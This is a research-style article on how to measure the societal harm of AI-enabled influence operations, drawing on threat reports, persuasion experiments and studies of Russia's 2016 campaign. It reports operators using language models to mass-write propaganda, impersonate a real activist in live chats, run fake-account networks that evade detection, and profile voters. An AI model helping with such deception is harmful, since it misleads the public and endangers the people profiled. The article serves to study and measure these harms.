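# Measuring the societal harm of AI-enabled mass persuasion and influence operations

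## What influence operations are and which harms can be measured

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what a population believes, discusses or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties, exile movements and advertising firms for hire all run them. Long before the internet, they were run through planted newspaper stories and front organisations. Social media made it easy to pose as a crowd of ordinary citizens, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made it easy to write that crowd's posts.

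Much of the recent evidence comes from AI companies, because operators use their models to draft material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind them and why. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a looser definition that covers efforts to influence individuals as well as publics and treats concealment as typical but not required. Both definitions depend on the operators' intent, and neither requires that the content be false or that anyone believe it, so counting operations does not measure the harm they cause.

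Most attempts to measure this kind of harm start from one Russian case. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, ran fake American social media accounts around the 2016 US presidential election. It also bought targeted advertisements and wrote false news articles. In *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019), the US Senate Intelligence Committee described the IRA as Kremlin-backed. The committee concluded that the IRA was trying to divide Americans along social, ideological and racial lines, as part of Russia's covert support for its favoured candidate. According to a 2018 US indictment, summarised by Fortune (2018), employees worked day and night shifts to post at times that fit US time zones, and an internal review faulted the operator of one Facebook group for publishing too little criticism of Hillary Clinton. According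 to Lawfare's *What the Mueller Report Tells Us About Russian Influence Operations*, networks of automated Twitter accounts amplified the fake accounts' posts, and US news outlets quoted the fake Americans as real people. Facebook later estimated that the IRA's accounts had reached as many as 126 million people, but this figure counts possible contact and doesn't measure the operation's effect.

### What operators use AI for

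The IRA had to pay people to work nights writing in American English. A language model removes most of that cost, and bulk writing is the most obvious use of AI in influence operations. Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news websites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency whose operators used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant. They sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented reporters, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. The operators appear to have worked for paying clients, since the politics changed from one market to the next.

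Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer the particular objection a person raises. In another case from the same set, people whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile, cloned a real activist's Telegram account. They had Claude read roughly 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic could tell, the contacts did not know that an AI was helping to write the replies. The operators also used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

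AI can also manage large numbers of fake accounts. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions, such as posting and replying, with little supervision, and an operator can use agents to keep many invented people, or personas, active at once. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operator who had Claude coordinate more than a hundred social media accounts to push clients' political narratives. Anthropic's 2026 cases include an Istanbul technology firm, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, that sold access to roughly a thousand fake X accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia. The operators used Claude to build and run the network, which had each account behave normally for a while before deployment and kept changing its internet address to escape detection. They also used census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

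These cases are a poor guide to how common such operations are, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel ones it had found, and a company sees only the operators who use its own models. They are also poor measures of what AI contributes. Operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, so the harm AI added may be much smaller than the harm the whole operation caused. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries, notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, so cheaper text often reduces only the smaller cost. Renée DiResta, a researcher of online propaganda, writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can raise both the quantity and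 the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains an open question.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Most AI researchers now define persuasion broadly, as any attempt to shape a belief or action that the target could in principle resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making.

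That is clear enough until someone has to classify a real message. Robert Noggle, a philosopher who has written on the subject since the 1990s, calls telling manipulation apart from other forms of power "both important and difficult" in *Manipulation in politics* (2021). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which its author revised in March 2026, sorts most of the proposed definitions into three families, and each of them has trouble with ordinary examples:

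- **Bypassing reason.** If "bypassing" means that the influence never enters the target's deliberation at all, then guilt trips and nagging do not count, though most people would call them manipulative. If it covers any non-rational influence, it also takes in graphic warnings about smoking and dressing well for a job interview.
- **Trickery.** Here the manipulator induces a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty state of mind. This fits Iago's treatment of Othello very well. It fits peer pressure badly, because the target may understand exactly what is going on.
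- **Pressure.** The manipulator makes refusal costly without going as far as coercion. Peer pressure now counts, but a quiet lie that puts no pressure on anyone does not.

A definition that counts either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Even an agreed definition would not settle how to classify mixed messages. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Political messages are often mixed too, with a true statistic next to an insult.

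Influence operations often conceal who is behind a text, even when the text itself is sound. Some philosophers hold that hiding one's intentions is what makes influence manipulative. On that view, an accurate argument about electricity prices becomes manipulative when a paid operator posts it as an ordinary citizen, because readers lose the chance to discount it. But a researcher who shows the same text to volunteers and measures how much their beliefs change will get the same result whoever wrote it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a set of experiments from Google DeepMind. They set out to study manipulation, but they call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because honest and manipulative parts of a conversation may both have contributed to the change.

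Researchers can make progress without settling the definition by separating process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, regardless of the result. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or behaviour. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves some process harm, because it fails to respect the person's capacity to decide, while rational persuasion involves none. Both can lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone honest, well-supported reasons to eat better, and the person might then develop an eating disorder.

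Process harm and outcome harm require different evidence. Process harm appears in the transcript, so a developer can look for it before releasing a model. Akbulut and colleagues did this by counting manipulative cues in the model's replies. Measuring outcome harm requires human participants, and experiments cannot ethically cause them real harm, so the same researchers used shifts in belief and small real commitments, including of money, as proxies. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, the number of cues did not consistently predict the shifts, so counting cues cannot replace testing with participants. There is also no known way to weigh the two harms against each other, such as by working out how many deceptive sentences are as bad as one changed vote.

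The choice between them also has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so a regulator enforcing that ban has to argue about outcomes.

### The chain from output to welfare

An operation does outcome harm through a series of steps, and a measurement can stop at any of them:

1. **Output:** the articles, posts, accounts and conversations that the operators produce.
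2. **Exposure:** people's actual or possible contact with that material.
3. **Changed belief:** what those people now think that they would not otherwise have thought.
4. **Changed behaviour:** a vote, a donation, a refused vaccine, an assault.
5. **Collective result:** what the individual acts add up to, such as an election result, an outbreak of disease or a riot.
6. **Loss of welfare:** how much worse off people are as a result, which is the link where the death and dollar thresholds in AI safety frameworks apply.

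Figures near the top of this list are easier to collect, but those near the bottom are more relevant. The French network shows that a large figure near the top can go with a small one further down. It produced 8,913 articles, but Anthropic found that most of the content it identified drew little observable engagement from real audiences. If each article had ten human readers, which is a generous assumption, there were about 89,000 readings, or some 4,500 for each of the 20 languages. If one reading in a hundred changed somebody's mind, the operation changed about 45 minds per language. Both assumptions are invented, but the true figures would have to be much higher for the articles to have had a significant political effect.

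Sometimes recorded views involve no human viewers. The Malaysian platform had a setting for the number of artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the prime minister's account. A view counter would record these as a million exposures even if no one had seen anything.

View counts can also understate how many people a false claim reaches. On 20 October 2026 a video, probably made with AI and linked to Russia, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a US Senate seat in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video's view count would not include people who encountered the claims only through these tools.

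### Which harms are candidates

El-Sayed and colleagues list eight types of harm from AI persuasion: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy. For political influence operations, six more specific harms are the most relevant, and they arise at different points in the causal chain.

| Harm | Where it enters the chain | What a measurer would look for |
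|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Changed belief | The share of people who accept a false claim, against similar people who never met it |
| Shifted votes | Changed behaviour | The vote shift: the net change in votes compared with what would have happened without the campaign |
| Distorted agenda | Exposure | The agenda effect: a change in what people talk about, as distinct from what they think |
| Lost trust | Exposure or changed belief | Falling confidence in news, elections or institutions, including among people who saw through the campaign |
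| Violence or illness | Changed behaviour | Injuries, deaths or cases of disease that the campaign brought about |
| Damage to autonomy | Exposure | How often people met deception or other manipulative techniques |

Only violence and illness can be measured in units that public health and insurance already use. Votes are easy to count, but it isn't clear that a changed vote makes anyone worse off. Akbulut and colleagues treat an outcome as harmful when it goes against the target's own interest. This test works for a bad investment but much less well for a vote, because an election affects everyone and people disagree about which result was bad.

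The rows also overlap. If a false story about a vaccine leads someone to refuse it and fall ill, the same event appears as a false belief and as an illness, and perhaps as lost trust in doctors. Adding the rows would count it two or three times.

A few harms don't depend on persuasion. The operators who cloned the Iranian activist's account sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Such a file could endanger the people in it even if none of them changed their minds.

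### Counterfactuals, control groups and intervals

People change their minds for many reasons, and a campaign's effect is only the part of the change that would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the campaign, so researchers estimate it from a control group of comparable people who did not receive the message. The safest way to make the groups comparable is to assign people to them at random, so that they differ on average only in what they receive.

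Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to place their view of a topic on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with an AI model for at least five turns each way, while the control group read information cards, and afterwards everyone reported their final view. The persuasive effect is the average difference between people who received the message and comparable people who did not. In a hypothetical example, if the people who chatted moved from 50 to 58 on average and the card readers moved from 50 to 55, the effect would be 3 points, though it would look like 8 without the control group.

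The measured effect depends on what the control group receives. In this experiment, the control group read cards that were also slanted, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A comparison with people who read nothing would measure something different and would probably show a larger effect. Similarly, the right way to measure what AI adds to propaganda is to compare an operation that uses AI with the same operation using human writers.

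A percentage point (pp) is the unit for differences between percentages. If support for a candidate rises from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or by 10% of its earlier level. Persuasion researchers also use percentage points for movement on a 0 to 100 attitude scale. On that scale, an average shift of 3 points could mean that everyone became slightly more favorable to a policy, which might change no votes, or that three people in a hundred went from total opposition to total support and the rest did not move.

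Any estimate from a sample of people also carries random error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. With 1,000 people in each group, and individual changes that typically differ from the average by about 25 points, an estimated effect of 3 points has an interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.2. With 100 people in each group, the interval is about −3.9 to 9.9, which is compatible with a large effect, no effect, or a message that backfired.

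An interval that includes zero does not prove that nothing happened, though readers often take it that way. Whether it is good evidence of no effect depends on the study's statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. In the example above, if the true effect is 3 points, the larger study would detect it about three times in four and the smaller one about one time in seven, so the smaller study would usually find no significant effect even though the message worked.

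## Counting a campaign's output and reach

Output and exposure are usually the only links in the chain that an outside investigator can observe. People commonly call exposure "reach", but they use that word for several different quantities, and a campaign can score high on one and close to zero on another.

Posts are the easiest part of a campaign to count. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the IRA published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups at its height in 2016. That figure reflects the staff's effort and doesn't show whether anyone read the posts.

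A view is one showing of one item. A hundred views may come from a hundred people or from one person who saw a hundred posts, so the number of unique people is usually well below the number of views. The average number of views per person doesn't show how unevenly exposure is spread. On Twitter, a small share of users accounted for most of the exposure to the IRA's posts.

Operators can also buy views or generate them with bots. In 2023, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed a pro-China network called Shadow Play, which had at least 30 YouTube channels and more than 4,500 videos with 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 per video. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review for the network-analysis company Graphika, reports that some of the videos had no comments and that fake accounts had probably written many of the comments on others. Either bots generated many of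 the views or real people played the videos without responding, and a public view count can't show which.

Follower counts have the same weakness. One operation that OpenAI disrupted ran an X account called Focus Lens News with 17,000 followers. The account dated from 2014, when it had another name, posted for three days and then went silent until mid-2024. This pattern is typical of a hijacked account, so the followers may have followed it for different content.

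Engagement by real people (comments, shares, replies) is better evidence of attention, if investigators can exclude fake accounts replying to each other. Pick-up by journalists or politicians is harder still to fake, because someone outside the operation must choose to repeat the story. Investigators still need to check who made that choice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 placed articles in several outlets, including the community section of the US site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication.

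Operators' own records can overstate a campaign's impact, because operators have bosses and clients to impress. A Russian group exposed at the same time used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny, the group took credit in those reports for events it had nothing to do with. OpenAI warned against taking the group's claims of impact at face value. Investigators therefore look for outside evidence. For instance, the group claimed to have posed as a Lima education authority in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, so the story did circulate, even if the group invented other claims.

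None of these quantities measures an effect, and SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) treats platform metrics as no more than intermediate variables.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, has long been wary of engagement statistics. In a lesson for the University of Michigan's *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, he recommends asking where a story is spreading and who is picking it up. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) uses those two questions to sort operations into six categories, which an investigator can assign from public evidence while an operation is still running. The right-hand column lists operations that OpenAI has placed in each category.

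| Category | What puts an operation there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It spreads within one community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", likely from China |
| Two | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | The Iranian operation's social media comments |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The "International Burke Institute", from Russia |
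| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | The Iranian operation's articles |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark", from Russia |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None of these cases |

For two years, OpenAI rated nearly all the operations it reported at the bottom of the scale. None of the first five scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In "Tech and Tariffs", a typical later case, the operators used ChatGPT to produce comments and cartoons attacking US trade policy, and fake accounts posted them on X. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found that most of the posts drew little or no engagement.

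The Burke Institute, a more elaborate fake, posed as an Israeli think tank and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from its website, 34 were copies of other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT to write the social media posts that advertised the site, but few people saw them. Their Telegram channels had larger audiences, generally 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the whole operation at the lower end of Category Three.

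The first high ratings came in October 2026, in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. "Dark Clark" ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and spread forgeries meant mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. During protests in Bolivia, it released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that the government denied the claim. OpenAI used such denials and fact-checks as evidence of reach. They show that a claim travelled far enough to worry officials, though officials may worry about a rumour that few people believe.

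The Iranian operation is more useful for working out what drives reach because the same people tried two methods. They placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented bylines in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). They also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, but hardly anyone liked or answered them. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. It also finds, across the 30 covert operations it has exposed, that those that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

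A high rating applies to the whole operation, and AI may have contributed little to it. In most cases OpenAI did not see the Dark Clark operators using its models to create campaign content. They did use ChatGPT to help with forged leaks and scripts for fake audio, but local employees produced much of the research centre's published work and, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI compared the operation to complex influence operations from before AI, with some of the workflows made easier.

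The scale also has limits that careful rating cannot fix. Its categories are ranks, so Category Four is not twice Category Two, and they don't specify how many people a campaign reached. A single repost by a celebrity can lift an obscure campaign to Category Five, while a campaign that millions of people see on one platform stays at Category Two. The Iranian articles reached Category Four although, as Johnson notes, they often drew few comments or reactions. A call for violence is enough to place a campaign in Category Six, regardless of how many people read it.

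*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* treats the scale as suitable for operations meant to go viral but inadequate for those that don't need wide exposure. For example, the cloned Telegram account that Anthropic found in use against Iranian activists would score near the bottom however badly it hurt the people it deceived. OpenAI ran into this problem with the Focus Lens News operation. It put the public part at the low end of Category Two and said it lacked the evidence to assess the covert part.

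### One propaganda site before and after AI

Threat reports describe operations that already use AI, so they can't show how much AI changed. Measuring that change requires an operation whose work is visible both before and after it adopted AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studies one such operation.

DC Weekly posed as an American news site, with invented journalists and a professional template, but belonged to a Russian influence operation. The operation used it to help launder more than a dozen false stories, passing them through apparently independent outlets to hide their origin. The best known claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Most of the site's other articles were probably there to make it look like a real newspaper.

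Until 20 September 2023, the operators filled the site by copying articles, largely from the Russian state outlet RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit, and swapping in their own name. That day they switched to rewritten stories, many of them from Fox News, which kept the facts and pictures of the originals but changed the wording. One of that day's articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained stray model output describing the slant it had been instructed to adopt, such as favouring Republicans or sounding cynical about NATO. The operators also used AI to score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to run.

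Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times its earlier level. To measure the range of topics, they used a statistical model that splits each article's vocabulary among 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of the split:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article on topic i. An article on a single topic has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as the article spreads more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that individual articles became more mixed. It doesn't measure the range of topics across the site, since a site that ran 28 articles, each on a different single topic, would average zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site as a whole had broadened, since AI could now translate Russian state media and add a partisan slant to mainstream reporting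 that lacked one.

The articles' subjects changed too. A second model scored how well each article fitted a statement such as "The text mentions guns". Between June and October, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39.

The researchers tested whether faster writing had made the articles less persuasive or the website less credible in a survey of 880 American adults. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and asked readers how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the credibility ratings differed by about 0.01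 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The older articles were copied from partisan outlets, so the survey compared the AI with experienced propagandists, and the AI did about as well. The evidence supports only a rough match, because a non-significant difference can hide a small real one and all 20 articles covered one subject. The survey also showed participants the articles directly, whereas other readers would have had to find DC Weekly first, and publishing 2.4 times as many articles does not mean having 2.4 times as many readers.

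### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

The jump in output is the study's clearest result, but its size depends on the baseline period. DC Weekly's output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch to AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had published 20 articles a day in the spring, 10 in late summer and 48 in the autumn. AI would then appear to have multiplied output by 2.4 compared with the spring, or by 4.8 compared with late summer. Wack and colleagues used the busier period, which gives the more cautious figure. They also found a significant jump when they tested for one at the date of the switch, but that kind of test relies most on the weeks closest to the date, and output was unusually low just before it.

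The slump may mean that the operators were reorganising, and that new staff or new money arrived together with the AI. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time, and the researchers say they cannot rule out other internal changes. Outside events could also explain some of the difference. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, 17 days after the switch, and any news site would have run more international stories that month. The researchers partly corrected for this by adjusting for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, and coverage of guns and crime still rose. Comparing the site with a similar one that had not adopted AI would have been a much better check, because both would have faced the same news.

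### More output, little more attention

Other evidence supports the finding on quantity. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine AI-enabled campaigns and concluded that AI had made production faster and larger while the quality stayed low. CopyCop, a Russia-linked network that uses language models to rewrite mainstream journalism, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Some of them published near-identical headlines or left AI prompts in the text. Falsos Amigos, very likely run from China, presented Chinese state television reports as independent news, but some of its thumbnail images still showed the broadcaster's logo.

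This is compatible with the DC Weekly survey, where AI did not detectably reduce quality, because the two studies measured different things. Wack and colleagues tested whether an article persuades people who read it to the end. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy looked at whole campaigns, including stiff synthetic presenters and badly imitated celebrity voices, and judged their success by public engagement. An article could persuade the people who finish it and still get little engagement because few people visit the website.

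Public engagement is a disputed measure of reach. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged that CopyCop had already achieved very high visibility, although its posts drew minimal engagement. Visibility can also mean a campaign's share of a public conversation, which researchers have estimated for the Russian operation Storm-1516.

The verdict on quality does not fit every campaign either. The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish its articles and placed them in real outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub and worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

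### The operations nobody finds

All of these figures come from detected operations. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy remark that the campaigns they reviewed used infrastructure that made them easy to recognise as fake. If sloppy operations are easier to detect, a sample of detected operations will look sloppy even if many skilful ones exist.

If investigators catch careless operations more often than careful ones, their files will understate the share of careful ones. Suppose they catch half of all careless operations and a tenth of careful ones, and have 28 careless cases and 2 careful ones on file. Careful operations then make up one in fifteen of the cases on file but about a quarter of all operations (20 out of 76). Nobody knows the real detection rates, so actual threat reports can't be corrected this way.

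Some of the bias favors successful campaigns, because an operation that makes the news attracts fact-checkers and investigators and is therefore easier to find than one that nobody reads. However, success may not reveal who is behind a campaign. Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Dark Clark reports provided information about campaigns that investigators had not previously attributed to Russia.

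AI companies can also miss parts of a campaign. OpenAI points out that operators may use different models at different stages of their work, so one company may see only the advertising for a campaign whose articles came from another company's model. OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute because the operators wrote their promotional posts with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models, which operators can download and run on their own machines, where no AI company can see the prompts.

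## Estimating what a past campaign changed: the Russian operation of 2016

To estimate what an operation changed, researchers need to know who saw it, what those people thought beforehand, and what they thought or did afterwards. Investigators usually expose an operation too late for anyone to record people's earlier views. The IRA's campaign is an exception, because academics were already surveying American Twitter users in 2016 and 2017. After Twitter identified the Russian accounts, the researchers could look for them in their respondents' feeds.

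*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is the study that comes closest to measuring an effect on votes. Its sample was 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in three waves between April and the end of October 2016, then asked them after the election whether they had voted and for whom.

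### Who had Russian posts in their feeds

Eady and colleagues could not see what their respondents read, so they listed the accounts each person followed, collected everything those accounts had posted in the eight months before the election (1.2 billion posts), and searched it for posts from the Russian accounts. They counted a post as an exposure if it could have appeared in someone's feed, even if that person never scrolled down to it. The count omits posts from any Russian account that Twitter failed to identify.

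By this measure, 63% of respondents had at least one IRA post in their feeds. About 51 million American adults used Twitter at the time, so the same share would be 32 million people. Most of the posts reached respondents through retweets by ordinary accounts, not because they followed a Russian account.

Very few people had many of these posts in their feeds. The top 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, or roughly 30,000 posts each. The top 10% accounted for 98%. The other 90% had about ten posts each over the eight months. Exposure to ordinary political content was much less concentrated. The top 1% accounted for 24% of exposures to posts from news media and 37% of those to posts from politicians.

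The people most exposed were also people the IRA had little need to persuade. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Even in the last month of the campaign, when the IRA was most active, the average respondent's feed had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians.

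### Whether votes or opinions moved

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed more since April. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers removes the influence of anything fixed about them, such as their upbringing, but not the influence of things that change. For instance, someone already drifting towards Trump might have started following accounts that retweeted the IRA, and the drift would then look like an effect of the Russian posts.

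The researchers found no sign of a shift towards Trump. Compared with nobody having Russian posts in their feed, the estimated change in the vote for Trump was −0.18 percentage points (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78). Two other measures gave estimates of about −0.4 points. One used respondents' ranking of the two candidates just before the election, and the other also counted people who had abandoned their preferred candidate for a third party or stayed at home. None of the three estimates was statistically significant.

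The study had few chances to observe persuasion, because exposure was heaviest among Republicans, and people who already preferred Trump in April could not switch to him later. Eady and colleagues got much the same results from a model that accounts for the April preference, so this limitation probably didn't distort the estimate. But it means the study can't show how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. The researchers warn that the results could well have been different if other people had received the posts.

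They also looked at respondents' ideology, how far apart respondents thought the candidates were, and their opinions on eight issues, such as the border wall and tariffs on China. Only two of these estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither indicated greater polarisation.

The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen limit. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the tests ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). But that is a high limit for political persuasion. Eady and colleagues mention a field experiment in which targeted issue advertisements moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. The Russian posts could have been ten times as effective as those advertisements and still fallen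 below the limit.

### People who interacted with the trolls

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, looked mainly at people who had more than the weak contact of having an IRA post in their feed. They used two surveys, from October and November 2017, of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Interactions could be direct, such as liking or retweeting an IRA post, or indirect, such as following an IRA account or following someone who mentioned one.

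The six outcomes covered how people felt about the other party, whether they would mind having its supporters as relatives or colleagues, two measures of ideology, and two measures of which political accounts they followed. Interacting with IRA accounts had no significant effect on any of them. People who mostly followed politicians and commentators from their own side were the most likely to interact, so Bail and colleagues suggest that the trolls may have failed to polarise Americans because they mostly reached people who were already polarised. Even among those who interacted, IRA accounts made up only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

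However, the main comparison included only 44 people who first interacted with the IRA between the surveys, against 1,106 who did not, because the researchers excluded anyone who had interacted with it before the first survey. A simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, that is a shift of nearly 11 points in a single month, which few political messages of any kind achieve.

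To address this weakness, Bail and colleagues also tried a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018. That gave them 213 people who had interacted at least once, 67 of them three times or more. They still detected no effect, but the only suitable survey question for that period asked people to place themselves on a five-point ideological scale. A person could become much angrier about immigration, or decide not to vote, without moving from "conservative" to "very conservative".

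The study's timing also matters, because Twitter had suspended many of the Russian accounts by late 2017 and the number active on a typical day had fallen from about 300 to about 100. Bail and colleagues say they could not determine whether the IRA influenced the 2016 election.

### Studies that did find a link

Damian Ruck and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion in *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (2019). They compared the number of retweets of IRA posts with the candidates' poll numbers over the campaign. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each series from the past values of both. Retweets "predict" the polls in this sense if including past retweets makes the poll forecast more accurate than using past polls alone.

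Every 25,000 additional retweets of the Russian accounts predicted a rise of about 1% in Trump's polls a week later, while the polls did not predict later retweets. According to Ruck, the link remained after correcting for the popularity of Trump's own tweets.

This result is weak evidence that the tweets caused the rise, because enthusiasm for Trump could have caused both. Reason (2019) argued the reverse, that pro-Trump posts got more attention as Republicans rallied to Trump and the election approached. The one-week gap doesn't rule this out. A newly enthusiastic supporter can retweet something within seconds, but pollsters need days to interview people and publish the results. Growing enthusiasm would therefore appear in the retweets first, even if no tweet had persuaded anybody.

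The study's data also have problems. The Washington Post's *No, Russian Twitter trolls didn't demonstrably push Trump's poll numbers higher* (2019) notes that the study put Trump at about 44% in mid-July 2016, while the polling site FiveThirtyEight never had him above 38.3%. The researchers seem to have averaged all the polls the site had collected, including many from one series that consistently overstated his support.

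The implied effect is also hard to believe. The IRA's most retweeted post before the election got 97,498 retweets. At Ruck's rate, that one post would have been worth almost 4 points to Trump if the retweets had all come in the same week. It was written as if by a liberal Black woman and seems to have been about race rather than the election. Clinton's poll numbers did not fall, although much of the IRA's material attacked her. In an interview for *New study shows Russian propaganda may really have helped Trump* (Dilanian, 2019), Ruck said he didn't know whether the trolls had affected the outcome of the election but couldn't rule it out.

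*Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact by Russia's Internet Research* (Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues, 2020) has a similar problem. It compared what people tweeted before and after an IRA account first contacted them. Those who responded tagged Hillary Clinton's account about 55% more often than before, while those who ignored the contact tagged it 15% more often, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Twitter users may have changed their behavior after contact* (2020). But people who were becoming more interested in the election would have been more likely both to answer a stranger's political tweet and to tweet about Clinton. One of the researchers, Shivakant Mishra, described the result as a correlation.

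One clever attempt to avoid this problem is *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022). The IRA's employees posted about 35% less on Russian public holidays. Most Americans don't know when these holidays fall, so the holidays should have little other connection to American politics, and trolling drops on them roughly as if at random. On those days, the Democrats' chances in election betting markets were at their highest and the Republicans' were at their lowest, which is consistent with the trolling having helped Trump.

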